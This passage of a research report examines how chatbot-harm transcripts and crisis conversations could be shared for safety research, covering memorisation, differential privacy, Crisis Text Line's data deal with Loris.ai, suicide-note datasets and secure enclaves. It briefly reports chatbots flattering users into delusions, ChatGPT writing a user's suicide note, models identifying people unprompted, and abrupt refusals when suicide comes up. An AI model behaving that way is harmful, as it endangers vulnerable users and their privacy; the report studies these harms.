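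This matters for overlapping excerpts like those in DelusionEval. If a developer fine-tuned on them, a sentence about Ruth could appear in several training examples, even if her brother wrote it only once. Removing the overlaps would help. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises earlier research in which removing duplicates reduced memorisation, while larger models memorised more and needed fewer repetitions.

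Memorisation also depends on how long a model is trained and how much other text is in the training set. *TRAP* (2026) reports that memorisation keeps rising after a model has reached its best score on held-out examples, and levels off only after about ten times as many passes through the data. Developers can therefore avoid some memorisation by stopping at the best score. *Hubble* (2025) found that models memorise sensitive passages less when the training set is larger. Survivors' transcripts would get little of this benefit in a small fine-tuning set.

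Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. The names were in the input records but not in the treatment plans the models were trained to write, so keeping a name out of the target answers did not fully protect it.

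The effect on exact names was modest, though. When the researchers supplied the preceding text and the first letter of a name, a small Llama model completed 91 names correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 25 before. A larger Llama model completed fewer than before. The comparison with the original model is essential because a model can produce a private-looking passage it has not memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a procedure that made a model produce both a famous sports quotation and a quotation from an athlete who spoke long after the model's training had ended. If a chatbot tells someone to trust what he has found, that alone is not evidence that it learned from the man's transcript.

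### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D be a dataset that includes the man's record and D′ the same dataset without it. For every set S of possible trained models, the training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so an outcome that had a 0.1% chance without his record could have a chance of nearly 15% with it. To achieve the guarantee, the developer limits how far each record can move the model's weights in one step and adds random noise to the total.

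Noor and colleagues used differential privacy with ε = 5 and extracted none of the details from any of the four models, even those repeated 50 times. Limiting each record's influence without adding noise only delayed extraction. The noise made the models less useful, some more than others. In the hospital experiment, differential privacy reduced one measure of name leakage by more than 60% but made training unstable.

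The zero in Noor and colleagues' experiment is better than their mathematical guarantee required. The guarantee covered one training example. For a detail that appears in 50 examples, the effective ε can be as high as 50 × 5 = 250, which guarantees practically nothing. The same would apply to a survivor who mentions Ruth in 50 excerpts.

To protect a survivor properly, the developer would have to count everything that person donated as one record. The noise then becomes a serious problem, because it must be large enough to hide any one person's whole contribution. If each training step uses all n people, the noise in each weight's average update has a standard deviation of

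σC ÷ n,

where C is the limit on one person's influence and σ sets the amount of noise. If both are 1, the result is about 0.056 with 18 people, the number behind DelusionEval, and 0.000056 with 18,000. A person's whole contribution has a length of at most 1, spread over what may be billions of weights, so with 18 people the noise would bury nearly everything the model could learn.

Even with more donors, differential privacy would remove some of what makes real transcripts valuable. It prevents a model from depending on any one person's data, so the model can learn a failure that hundreds of people experienced but not one that appears in only one transcript. It also doesn't protect against someone reading the transcript itself.

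### How the risk differs between uses

A private replay test carries the least risk because it leaves the weights unchanged. But models still read the text, and three of the models tested in *AgentDoxx* identified 15 to 28% of the synthetic interviewees without searching the web. A model may also identify someone without being asked to. When Ko and colleagues asked for an ordinary analysis of two invented datasets, Claude 4.5 linked the one person who appeared in both datasets 70 to 80% of the time. A tester should therefore turn off web search, store only the scores and use a model whose provider won't keep the text.

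A restricted dataset adds the risk that a recipient may recognise a donor or train a model on the data. A classifier that returns only labels is safer than a chatbot, but this advantage shrinks if the developer publishes the weights, because others can then examine what the model has stored. In one experiment, Szep and colleagues extracted names from a model even though its task was only to choose a category.

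A public chatbot fine-tuned on transcripts carries the most risk, because millions of strangers could question it.

People who favour sharing transcripts can argue that contracts, small excerpts and controlled access make the risk of re-identification manageable. Of these, small excerpts have the best evidence. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In each case, 90% of the matches were correct. But DelusionEval includes up to 99 excerpts from one person. Pham and colleagues could group anonymous conversations by author much better than chance, so a recipient might be able to put some of a person's excerpts back together. An archive should limit the total text from each person as well as the length of each excerpt.

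None of these experiments tested whether contracts prevent re-identification. Stanford's agreement forbids attempts to identify participants, which gives an honest researcher a strong reason not to try. But an attempt costs a few dollars at most, and the university would probably never learn of it. The case for controlling access to the text is stronger, because every re-identification experiment here began with someone who had it. Wen and Li have withheld even their synthetic interviews and are designing a service that would let researchers run tests without receiving the interviews.

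An archive could also measure its own risk before releasing anything, as Lermen and colleagues suggest. Donors could confirm or reject the names a model proposed, which would reveal the true error rate, something the Anthropic interviews could not do. The test would have to be small because web searches would send details from the transcripts to outside companies. Without waiting for the result, the archive should assume that a reader can identify donors whose stories are already in the press, and tell those donors so before they consent.

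## Crisis Text Line and the sharing of crisis conversations with a company

Controlled access protects people only if the archive's operator chooses the right users to admit. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, removed identifying details from its conversations with people in crisis and let outsiders use them only in secure systems. It still drew public outrage in January 2022 because one of those outsiders was a company that made customer-service software.

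Crisis Text Line has run a free text line since 2013. A person in crisis (a texter) can write at any hour, and a trained volunteer replies. By 2022 the service had handled 219 million messages, according to *Suicide hotline shares data with own for-profit, raising ethics concerns* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The charity used these messages to train volunteers and to move those in most danger to the front of the queue when too many people wrote at once. Founding board member danah boyd defends both uses in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). Texters had not explicitly agreed to either, but she thought it would be unethical not to use lessons from earlier conversations to help the next person.

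### A research programme that barred commercial use

In February 2016 the charity invited academics to apply for access. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes the review process. Charity staff reviewed each proposal, then passed the promising ones to a data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions. A successful team also needed approval from its own university's ethics board, and both the university and the lead researcher had to sign the data use agreement.

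Crisis Text Line accepted 20 of the more than 100 teams that applied. It turned away projects that targeted for-profit ventures or planned to make money from the results. Each team got only the data its project needed, for up to a year, on a remote computer with copying and exporting switched off. Staff checked results and manuscripts for anything that might identify a texter.

The pilot cost about $900,000, or $45,000 per accepted team, a useful figure for anyone proposing a secure enclave for survivors' transcripts. The first teams waited about nine months for access. Many had no funding for the work and did it at weekends, and none had published an analysis when Pisani and colleagues wrote their paper. The charity replaced the programme with short residencies at its office and a few long-term research partners.

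### From crisis support to customer service

While the pilot ran, the charity promised on its website "no commercial use. Never ever ever." In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, Tim Reierson (2024) used archived web pages and public records to trace what happened next. Reierson had volunteered for the charity, so his own words are in the data. The promise was gone from the research page by 29 July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed on 16 November and received a licence to use the de-identified conversations on 10 January 2018.

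Nancy Lublin, the founder of Crisis Text Line, ran both the charity and Loris. In an early post, *What is Loris.ai?*, the charity described itself as Loris's majority shareholder and said it hoped the company would help keep the text line free.

Gant News reported at the launch that Loris would train employees to handle difficult conversations at work, using software built on more than 60 million messages. Reierson found that the company was already describing customer-service software in March 2018. By August 2021, Loris was selling a chat tool that estimated a customer's mood and helped customer-service representatives reply. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris said intelligence drawn from nearly 200 million of the charity's messages was "at the core of the AI".

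According to boyd, the board had refused to sell data outright and had rejected any plan that gave Loris full access to the charity's systems. It modelled the company's agreement on the one for researchers, with controlled access to scrubbed data, but only the technical protections carried over. Eysenbach (2025) writes in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that the data ethics committee was apparently not consulted about Loris, and that the charity's own rule against for-profit projects would have excluded a company like Loris.

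In June 2020 the charity's employees raised serious concerns about how it was run, including some about data. The board changed the leadership, ordered audits and froze the Loris agreement, intending to reconsider it in 2022. Before it did, Politico reported on the agreement on 28 January 2022. The charity initially defended the arrangement. Three days after the report, Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced that the charity had ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

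Dena Trujillo, the charity's current chief executive, puts the request more strongly in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025), writing that the charity "required" Loris to return or delete the data. Neither statement mentions the models Loris had already trained. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include data from businesses, but deleting the crisis messages would not remove what the software had learned from them.

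### Four claims in the charity's defence

The charity sent every new texter an automatic reply with a link to its terms, and treated those who continued as having agreed. A 15-year-old who texts at two in the morning because she is afraid of what she might do is unlikely to open that link. If she had opened it at the time of the pilot, she would have read in the passage about research that the charity typically shared data with trusted researchers to "create a better experience for our texters". She could not have guessed from this that her messages would be used to help businesses calm angry customers.

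The same terms of service also gave the charity broad rights over the data, according to Reierson, so it may have had legal permission. But boyd, who voted for the arrangement, had always assumed that nobody read the terms, and writes that "A ToS is not consent".

She does think other values sometimes outweigh consent. For example, the charity sends emergency services to a texter whose life is in imminent danger, even if the texter objects. That is a good argument for breaking confidentiality to save a life, but not for sharing conversations to develop customer-service software.

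WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* proposes a test: would you keep texting if the first reply said your conversation would help a for-profit company build a customer-support tool? Some people would stop, possibly when they most needed help. If an organisation can't safely mention a use at the start of a conversation, it shouldn't treat continued texting as consent to that use.

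**Crisis Text Line de-identified the data.** In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, its first response to the report, the charity said its software removed names, addresses, cities, phone numbers and other details, and was designed to remove too much rather than too little. Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, as the re-identification experiments showed. The charity knew this, and boyd says that is why researchers got only limited data, under contracts that forbade re-identification.

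The charity also cited two endorsements, neither of which covered Loris. One came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had once called the charity "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) replied that it had written this about academic research, after a discussion with the charity but without a technical review. The other was the paper by Pisani and colleagues, which concerned non-commercial sharing. Reierson counted, from their affiliations, 12 of its 13 authors who worked for the charity or sat on one of its advisory bodies. The journal later added the undeclared ties in a *Correction* (2024).

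EPIC objected mainly that the arrangement extracted commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments. It argued that even perfect anonymization could not fix this.

**The revenue would support the service.** This was a serious reason, because grants were hard to sustain and many texters had no insurance the charity could have billed. Technology companies were referring people in crisis to the charity while paying little or nothing towards the cost. A stake in a successful company could have paid for more help.

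Crisis Text Line ultimately received no financial gain from sharing its data with Loris, according to Trujillo. The arrangement also risked the trust that leads people to text the charity. A charity that owns shares in a company receiving its data has a financial reason to give that company generous access. The technology companies could have paid for the referrals, which would have raised money without involving anyone's messages.

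**Software that teaches empathy does good.** This mattered more to boyd than the money. She hoped that if more people learned the skills of a crisis counsellor, fewer would need a crisis line. That is plausible for a course that teaches managers to listen, but much less plausible for a tool that helps companies answer complaints, which would benefit someone in crisis only very indirectly.

Loris might also have managed without the conversations. The charity already had a training curriculum based on years of experience, and its staff could have adapted it for offices without giving the company any texter's words.

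### Which complaints would a suicide safeguard still face?

Critics of the Loris deal often treated three complaints as one: that texters had not really consented, that the charity used their words for something other than crisis care, and that a private company stood to profit. If the same conversations were used to train something else, some of these complaints could apply without the others.

| Use of the conversations | No real consent | Change of purpose | Private profit |
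|---|---|---|---|
| Loris's customer-service software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The charity's own tool for finding urgent messages | Yes | Hardly | No |
| A suicide classifier built by a university for any chatbot | Yes | Partly | No |
| A suicide classifier built by a chatbot company for its product | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The consent complaint applies to every use, because a good purpose doesn't make terms easier to read in a crisis. How much it should count depends on the use. When the charity uses messages to improve its queue, texters benefit from earlier texters' messages and help later ones with their own. Most would probably accept that exchange if someone explained it when they were calmer.

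To the person texting, research on crisis care is already different from the care itself, and a suicide safeguard for chatbots is further from what they came for. The safeguard is still meant to keep people in crisis alive, so the change of purpose is far smaller than with Loris. But some texters chose this service because a human being would answer, and they may not want their words used to improve a machine that other people turn to instead.

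The British text line Shout drew criticism even though it had no for-profit company like Loris. The New Daily's *Royals' mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022) reports that Shout told users "individual conversations cannot and will not ever be shared", then let researchers study conversations on a secure server with the identifying details removed. The lack of profit doesn't excuse breaking that promise. A charity that may want to use conversations to train safeguards should say so before it collects them, and should not promise more privacy than it intends to give.

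The complaint about profit also applies if a commercial chatbot company does the training. EPIC objects to commercial use however carefully the charity processes the data, so its position would seem to rule this out. That seems too strict. Loris's customers gained from crisis conversations without making anyone in crisis safer, whereas a company that sells a chatbot with a better suicide classifier gains partly because its users are safer. Refusing such a company the data might protect the dignity of past texters but leave future users less safe.

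The worry is that the company would also use the crisis conversations for a new and more profitable purpose. They contain thousands of hours of skilled, warm replies from volunteers, which a developer could use to make a chatbot that people confide in for longer. This would go against the charity's own principles, because boyd insisted that its data should help counsellors and never replace them.

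A licence could allow the transcripts to be used to build a classifier or a test, but forbid training the chatbot on them. It would need to cover trained models as well as files, let an outside auditor check compliance, and settle what happens if the company goes bankrupt. The charity should hold no shares in the company. The charity's ethics committee should review the deal and have the power to refuse it, a chance it never had with Loris.

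Survivors who donate chatbot transcripts are in a much better position to consent than Crisis Text Line's texters. They can usually decide after the crisis has passed, unlike someone who presses a feedback button during a delusion, and they can refuse to share their transcripts with the company whose chatbot harmed them. But their consent means little if the recipient can later change the terms, as Crisis Text Line did with its 2016 promise.

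### The charity's rules now

The charity has improved its explanations since 2022, adding a plain summary to the top of its privacy policy. An outside ethics board has overseen its in-house research since 2023. Texters can ask it to delete their conversations by texting DELETE.

The limits on sharing are looser than those improvements suggest. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated in April, still treats starting a conversation as agreement and lets the charity share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason". The charity keeps such data indefinitely and can't take back what it has already shared, so a texter who sends DELETE a year later may be too late. Under its *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy* (2026), volunteers can't have transcripts deleted, though the charity will make reasonable efforts to de-identify their side.

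Oddly, the policy protects a survey comment more than the conversation it follows. The charity may ask a texter's permission before publishing an anonymous version of the comment, but it needs no further permission to share the de-identified conversation. It already asks some texters whether it may contact them afterwards, and it could use that contact to ask permission to share the conversation.

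Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* (2026) forbids staff and volunteers from putting texters' messages into outside services such as ChatGPT, or using such services to draft replies. This prevents a careless volunteer from exposing a conversation, but the privacy policy would still allow the charity to license de-identified conversations to an AI company. Nothing suggests that the charity plans to do so, but it has not restored its old ban on commercial use.

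In August 2026, Crisis Text Line joined the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, to help write standards for how AI products respond to young people at risk of suicide or self-harm. The institute expects to publish the first standards in late 2026 or early 2027. Crisis Text Line (2026) described its contribution as frontline expertise and did not announce any transfer of conversations. The charity's staff can explain how teenagers signal distress, and the institute can use that to write tests for chatbots without any developer receiving a texter's messages.

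## Suicide notes and donated posts in suicide-prevention research

Crisis Text Line collected messages from people asking for help. Suicide researchers have also studied notes people left for their families, posts they wrote for friends and, in one project, posts they donated for research. These projects are a useful precedent for an archive of survivors' transcripts because the researchers had to decide who could give permission, who would read the text and how outsiders could use it.

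### A database of suicide notes

In 1949 the psychologist Edwin Shneidman came across hundreds of suicide notes at the Los Angeles County coroner's office while looking into two cases. The discovery began his lifelong study of suicide, according to UCLA Library Special Collections, which holds his papers. His collection later became part of a database at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center. A psychiatrist there had told John Pestian, a clinical scientist, that 40 suicidal children came to the emergency room each week and that staff struggled to decide what to do with them. Pestian hoped a computer could learn to recognise suicidal language.

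*Sentiment Analysis of Suicide Notes* (Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues, 2012) describes a database of notes by 1,319 people, collected between 1950 and 2011. Some came from bereaved relatives. Cincinnati Magazine's *Last Words* (2014) tells how Jean Baker heard Pestian on the radio, tracked him down and gave him the note her son had left. "This means the world to me," she said. The local paper hadn't reported her son's death, and she wanted his words to have a place somewhere.

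The people who wrote the coroner's notes were dead and couldn't be asked for permission, and Pestian and colleagues don't mention asking their families. Under UCLA's terms for Shneidman's papers, copyright stays with the creators and their heirs, so a library or hospital can own a physical note without holding the copyright to its text.

To de-identify the notes, the researchers changed every woman's first name to Jane, every man's to John and every surname to Johnson. They replaced addresses with the hospital's own and moved dates within the same year. They kept the writers' spelling and grammar. The notes remained readable, but in a note to a wife and a daughter, the two would both be called Jane. The method also seems to have missed some details. One sentence printed in the paper contains a woman's name other than Jane, and another describes a landmark near the place where police would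 find the writer.

In 2011 the hospital used the notes for a competition organised with i2b2, a US biomedical computing programme. Twenty-four teams wrote software to label each sentence with any of 15 categories, 13 for emotions such as guilt and love and two for information and instructions. The main score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the software's labels that were right) with recall R (the share of the right labels that it found):

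F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The winning team, from the Open University, had a precision of 0.582, so about two in five of the labels it assigned were wrong. Its recall was 0.649 and its F1 was 0.614. The lowest F1 of any team was 0.297.

Pestian and colleagues concluded that human-like performance was within reach, because many teams' scores were close to the human readers' level of agreement with one another. But these are different measures, and the researchers acknowledge that the relation between them isn't clear. The competition also used only notes by people who had died, so even software that labeled guilt perfectly might be unable to tell whether a living person who writes about guilt is in danger.

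An earlier experiment did compare real notes with invented ones, which Shneidman had collected in the 1970s by asking men at a union hall what they would write if they were going to kill themselves. Pestian told Cincinnati Magazine that a computer distinguished the two 80% of the time, while mental health professionals were right about half the time. However, the real notes averaged 120 words and the invented ones 66, so the computer might have relied more on length than on signs of despair. A fifth of the real writers gave away possessions in their notes, and none of the men at the union hall did. A language model playing a suicidal user could leave out the same kind of practical detail.

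### What the bereaved volunteers added

Volunteers had to label the notes before the competition. The researchers contacted about 1,500 members of online communities, mostly for people bereaved by suicide. Of these, 169 completed the training by labelling ten notes, and 64 finished the whole task by labelling 50 more. Seventy per cent of the volunteers had lost someone to suicide, most often a child, and 18% were mental health professionals. Labelling a note took 4.4 minutes on average, so 50 notes took almost four hours.

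The volunteers' clearest contribution was their labor. Pestian and colleagues thought the competition probably couldn't have been run without them. Michelle Linn-Gust, who helped recruit the volunteers and had lost her sister to suicide, said some asked for more notes.

There is little evidence that bereavement made people better at labelling. The readers' chance-corrected agreement on sentences was 0.546, compared with 0.61 in the researchers' earlier project on radiology reports. The researchers kept a label only if at least two readers had chosen it, and in about 37% of sentences, only one reader had chosen a particular label. A preliminary analysis suggested that the volunteers used a smaller set of labels than mental health professionals did. The researchers weren't sure whether this had biased the results.

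The volunteers were also reading strangers' notes, so a mother's knowledge of how her own son wrote didn't help. According to Linn-Gust, some volunteers were disappointed that the notes revealed so little, since most dealt with practical matters.

Survivors of chatbot harm could contribute more by labelling their own transcripts. For example, a survivor might remember that he laughed off the chatbot's first ten flattering replies but that the eleventh kept him awake, which a clinician couldn't learn from the text. Because he might also misremember, a clinician should label the transcript separately, and the researchers should keep both sets of labels, including where they disagree.

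Reading such material can be distressing. *Annotateurs volontaires investis et éthique de l'annotation de lettres de suicidés* (Cohen, Pestian and Fort, 2015) discusses the volunteers' empathy and the possible effects of the work on them as ethical questions. The project had asked applicants how long ago their loss was and whether they had a diagnosis of mental illness. It offered them support and let them leave at any time, and 17 withdrew. The 2012 paper doesn't report how the volunteers felt afterwards.

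*Ethical considerations in sensitive suicide research reliant on non-clinical researchers* (2016) reports interviews with eight research assistants who processed hospital records of self-harm and suicide attempts. They often felt unprepared for the detail, became deeply drawn into individual stories, and were exhausted after working alone with the records for long periods. Survivors or bereaved relatives who label transcripts for an archive may face similar risks, so the archive should limit how much each person reads and check on them afterwards.

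Each team in the competition had received the notes under a data use agreement. Pestian and colleagues called the collection permanently available, but *CEASE, a Corpus of Emotion Annotated Suicide notes in English* (Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya, 2020) reports that its distribution later stopped. Ghosh and colleagues made a public replacement from about 205 notes they found on news sites and blogs and in a book. They replaced names with tags, but the paper lists web pages they searched, including news stories about named people. Closing an archive may therefore lead researchers to use less protected material, for which no relative gave permission.

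### OurDataHelps and the secure enclave

OurDataHelps, a website run by the technology company Qntfy, asks people to donate social media posts and other digital records for mental health research. Donors include people who have attempted suicide, relatives of people who died by suicide, and others who want to help. Donors also answer questions about mental health and the dates of any suicide attempts, so researchers can compare what someone wrote with what happened next.

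*Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes the CLPsych 2021 shared task, a competition that used some of these donations. Teams had to predict from a person's tweets whether that person had attempted suicide. The organisers used only public tweets and de-identified them first.

The organisers began with 3,631 donors, 1,613 of whom had attempted suicide, in some cases fatally. They kept only those who had donated Twitter data and given a gender, a date of birth and the date of an attempt, which left 250 people who had attempted suicide. Of these, 97 had posted in the six months before the attempt and 68 in the last 30 days. The organisers matched each one with a donor of the same gender who had not attempted suicide and had a similar age and number of tweets.

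The teams could work with the tweets only in a secure enclave run by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. A researcher logged in to a remote desktop through a web browser and from there sent programs to a group of computers that held the data. None of these machines had internet access. The researcher couldn't print, take a screenshot, or copy and paste between the enclave and an ordinary computer. NORC staff reviewed every file a team wanted to bring in or take out.

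Qntfy needed an agreement only with NORC, which then signed one with each team. This arrangement would suit a support group that held survivors' transcripts, because the group wouldn't have to negotiate with 20 universities or judge the security of their computers. Researchers could still remember what they read in the enclave, so the teams also had to agree not to identify anyone.

These controls made the work much less convenient. Teams waited longer than they expected for accounts. NORC had installed more than 4,000 software packages in advance, but many teams needed others, and requesting them caused long delays. A researcher who tried to avoid the wait by recreating code inside the enclave couldn't paste it in. Support staff kept US hours, which was a problem for teams on other continents, and unplanned downtime left teams less time before the deadline.

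Of the 21 teams that joined, five submitted results on time. In the suicide-note competition, where teams received the data, 24 of 35 did. The enclave probably explains some of the difference, but the tasks differed and MacAvaney and colleagues don't report why each team dropped out. They recommend admitting teams gradually and giving them more time, and extended every team's access by several months. Some teams were grateful for data they could not otherwise have used.

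### How well the models predicted suicide attempts

The organisers supplied a baseline model that counted words and pairs of words. The table compares it with the submission that had the highest F1 in each task.

| Tweets used | Model | Attempts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | Baseline | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Last 30 days | Best submission | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Last six months | Baseline | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
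| Last six months | Best submission | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the 30-day task, the best submission detected two more attempts than the baseline but also raised two more false alarms. In the six-month task, the best submission detected no more attempts than the baseline but reduced the false alarms from five to one, with an F1 of 0.815. The paper's conclusion gives a top F1 of 0.823, but the results table lists that number as an F2 score, which gives recall more weight.

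The test included so few people that even the best result is uncertain. One false alarm among 15 people is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 32%. The team that did best with six months of tweets scored below the baseline with 30 days of tweets.

Half the people in the test had attempted suicide, which makes the task much easier than finding such people in the general population. Suppose 500 of 100,000 people will attempt suicide in a given period. If the six-month model performed as well on all 100,000 as it did in the test, it would correctly flag about 367 of the 500 and wrongly flag about 6,633 others, so only one flag in 19 would be right. Real use would probably be harder still, because the competition used each person's tweets only up to the known date of the attempt, which nobody would know in advance.

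MacAvaney and colleagues cite two reviews of the wider research. Franklin and colleagues (2017) concluded that prediction of suicidal thoughts and behaviour had not improved in 50 years. Schafer and colleagues (2021) found that machine learning predicted suicide risk significantly better than traditional theory-based methods. Both findings can be true, because a method can be clearly more accurate than a poor one and still be too inaccurate for deciding who needs help.

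### Posts that nobody donated

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of finding donors by collecting public posts. For *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018), Shing, Nair and colleagues used SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people support one another through suicidal thoughts. They identified 11,129 people who had posted there and had at least ten posts across Reddit, and collected their posts from SuicideWatch and other forums, more than 1.5 million in total. They then added the same number of people who had not posted on SuicideWatch.

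This produced a far larger dataset than the Twitter competition's, but it had no record of what happened to the people in it. The researchers instead asked four suicide-risk specialists to judge 245 of the SuicideWatch users from their posts. The specialists' average agreement was 0.81. Paid online workers, who judged a larger group, reached only 0.55. The workers' errors were usually overestimates of risk, and they rated 51 of the 115 people whom the specialists considered at moderate risk as severe.

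A detailed guide to risk factors seems to have helped the specialists agree. The two who received it had an agreement of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the two who relied on their training. The comparison is small, but it supports giving clinicians a detailed written guide when they rate chatbot replies.

Access to the dataset is restricted, although the data came from a public source. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset*, applicants need approval from an ethics board, and a supervisor's approval isn't enough for a graduate student. Three members of a five-person committee, set up with the American Association of Suicidology, then review the request. The university's own ethics board had classed the dataset as exempt research, a category for existing data that is publicly available or doesn't identify people.

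The committee can turn away a careless researcher, but it can't give the people who posted any say in how their posts are used. Someone who writes on SuicideWatch is asking other users for help, and may never have considered that a university would keep the post and everything else they wrote on Reddit. The same applies to a survivor who posts part of a chatbot transcript online to ask whether anyone else has seen such replies, because making the text public is not the same as donating it.

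In 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of people a subscriber followed and alerted the subscriber when a tweet suggested distress. The charity hadn't asked the people whose tweets it scanned, and the app drew strong objections. Critics pointed out that an abusive former partner could subscribe as easily as a worried friend, and the charity withdrew the app soon after launch. MacAvaney and colleagues cite it as an example of the well-intentioned missteps that make organisations reluctant to share data.

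The Maryland dataset is less intrusive because it doesn't send anyone an alert about a particular person, but a safeguard built from it could. People who accept research on their posts may still object to a system that monitors them, so an archive should ask about research and monitoring separately.

### What carries over to chatbot replies

The modest accuracy of these suicide-prediction models is not a reason to doubt replay tests, because a judge model assesses whether a reply was appropriate to what the person had written, not what the person will do. If someone hints at suicide, the chatbot should ask about it, even if that person would never have made an attempt. Prediction matters more when a company uses a classifier to decide whether to alert a relative, because a false alarm could embarrass or endanger the user.

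Developers shouldn't expect a classifier trained on tweets or suicide notes to work well on chatbot conversations. MacAvaney and colleagues note that models do better when their training text resembles the text they will process in use. A suicide note is usually addressed to someone the writer knows and contains no replies, while a chatbot user is often answering a question. The notes might help directly in one situation, when a user asks a chatbot to write one. ChatGPT wrote Sophie Rottenberg's suicide note the third time she asked, and a classifier that recognised such a note could have stopped the reply before she saw it.

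The Stanford archive has no transcripts from people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm, but OurDataHelps also suggests a way to get them. More than half of the OurDataHelps donors, 2,018 of 3,631, had not attempted suicide. People who haven't been harmed will evidently donate sensitive records if asked to help with prevention. A transcript archive could recruit such people and match each survivor with a donor of similar age who had sent a similar number of messages. Researchers could then learn whether chatbot flattery was more common in the conversations that went wrong.

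### Linking donated transcripts to health records

Psychiatrists now want to connect chatbot transcripts with what happened to the people who wrote them. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. A calm person and an agitated one may write nearly the same words. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, and a patient with disorganised thoughts may pose no danger to anyone.

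Suppose the man with the number plates stops writing. He may have gone to hospital, or he may have slept for the first time in days and lost interest in the plates. A judge model would give the chatbot's last reply the same score in both cases.

Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records showing hospital admissions, medication changes, self-harm and the use of mental health law. They would use as little data as possible, store identifiers separately and work in secure research environments.

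Such records could help settle disputes about how a chatbot should respond. Many chatbots refuse abruptly when a user mentions suicide, and a simple test might count that as safe. Morrin and colleagues point to research on crisis lines suggesting that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt someone's recovery from a crisis. If researchers knew what people did after a chatbot refused, they could test whether an abrupt refusal has the same effect.

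The paper presents this as a way to replace anecdotes with "denominators and effect sizes". To calculate these, researchers would also need to link the records of people who had similar conversations and stayed well. They would still miss anyone who never saw a clinician.

Linking the data would make donors easier to identify and could make people who know them more likely to see their transcripts. If the man's records were at the clinic where Ruth works, someone outside the clinic should do the linking.

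Morrin and colleagues suggest that donors could join supervised, low-risk experiments comparing chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. This part of their proposal needs more caution, because someone who has recently recovered from a delusion that a chatbot encouraged should not have to talk to a more flattering one to help researchers measure the effect.

The Center for Humane Technology has a broader plan that doesn't depend on clinicians. It wants independent repositories where any chatbot user could donate conversations by pressing a button. It cites the UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers from any country study the data, and the European Genome-phenome Archive, which releases data only under strict consent terms. It is still asking researchers what such a repository should contain.

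The Center suggests following the same anonymised person across many conversations, recording whether features such as memory were on, and linking the transcripts to measures such as loneliness. Records this detailed would raise the risk of re-identification, so the repository should use an enclave from the start and budget for staff to run it.

A transcript repository would also need many more donors than its researchers expect to study. Only 6% of the OurDataHelps donors who had attempted suicide met the requirements for the six-month task. If the repository lost donors at the same rate, it would have to recruit about 16,600 survivors to get 1,000 whose records were complete enough to use. Asking for dates and outcomes when people donate would reduce that number.

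## Abuse images and toxic text in content-moderation datasets

The people who gave their posts to OurDataHelps knew they were helping researchers, but nobody asked for permission from the people pictured in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. Some of the images showed children, including children being abused.

### Abuse images in a protective tool

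The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that finds abuse images online and demands their removal, examined the NudeNet dataset in 2025. It used image-matching software, then checked the results by hand. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the charity reported finding nearly 680 images of minors that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors.

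That is about one image in every 1,000. The true number may be higher, because the charity searched only for abuse images it had seen before. The images in NudeNet came from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites, and anyone who gathers pictures in bulk from these sites can pick up abuse images without noticing.

The charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier.

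Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered NudeNet for download since June 2019. After the charity sent a removal notice, the identified images disappeared from the site. The removal didn't affect the classifier or the copies researchers had already downloaded. The charity's recommendations cover checking datasets and letting users report abusive content, but not models that developers have already trained.

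The survivors' 680 images made up only 0.1% of the collection, so they can't have contributed much to the classifier, and retraining it without them would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly. A developer who leaves survivors' transcripts in general training text makes a similar mistake, because this puts the people in them at risk and barely improves the safeguard.

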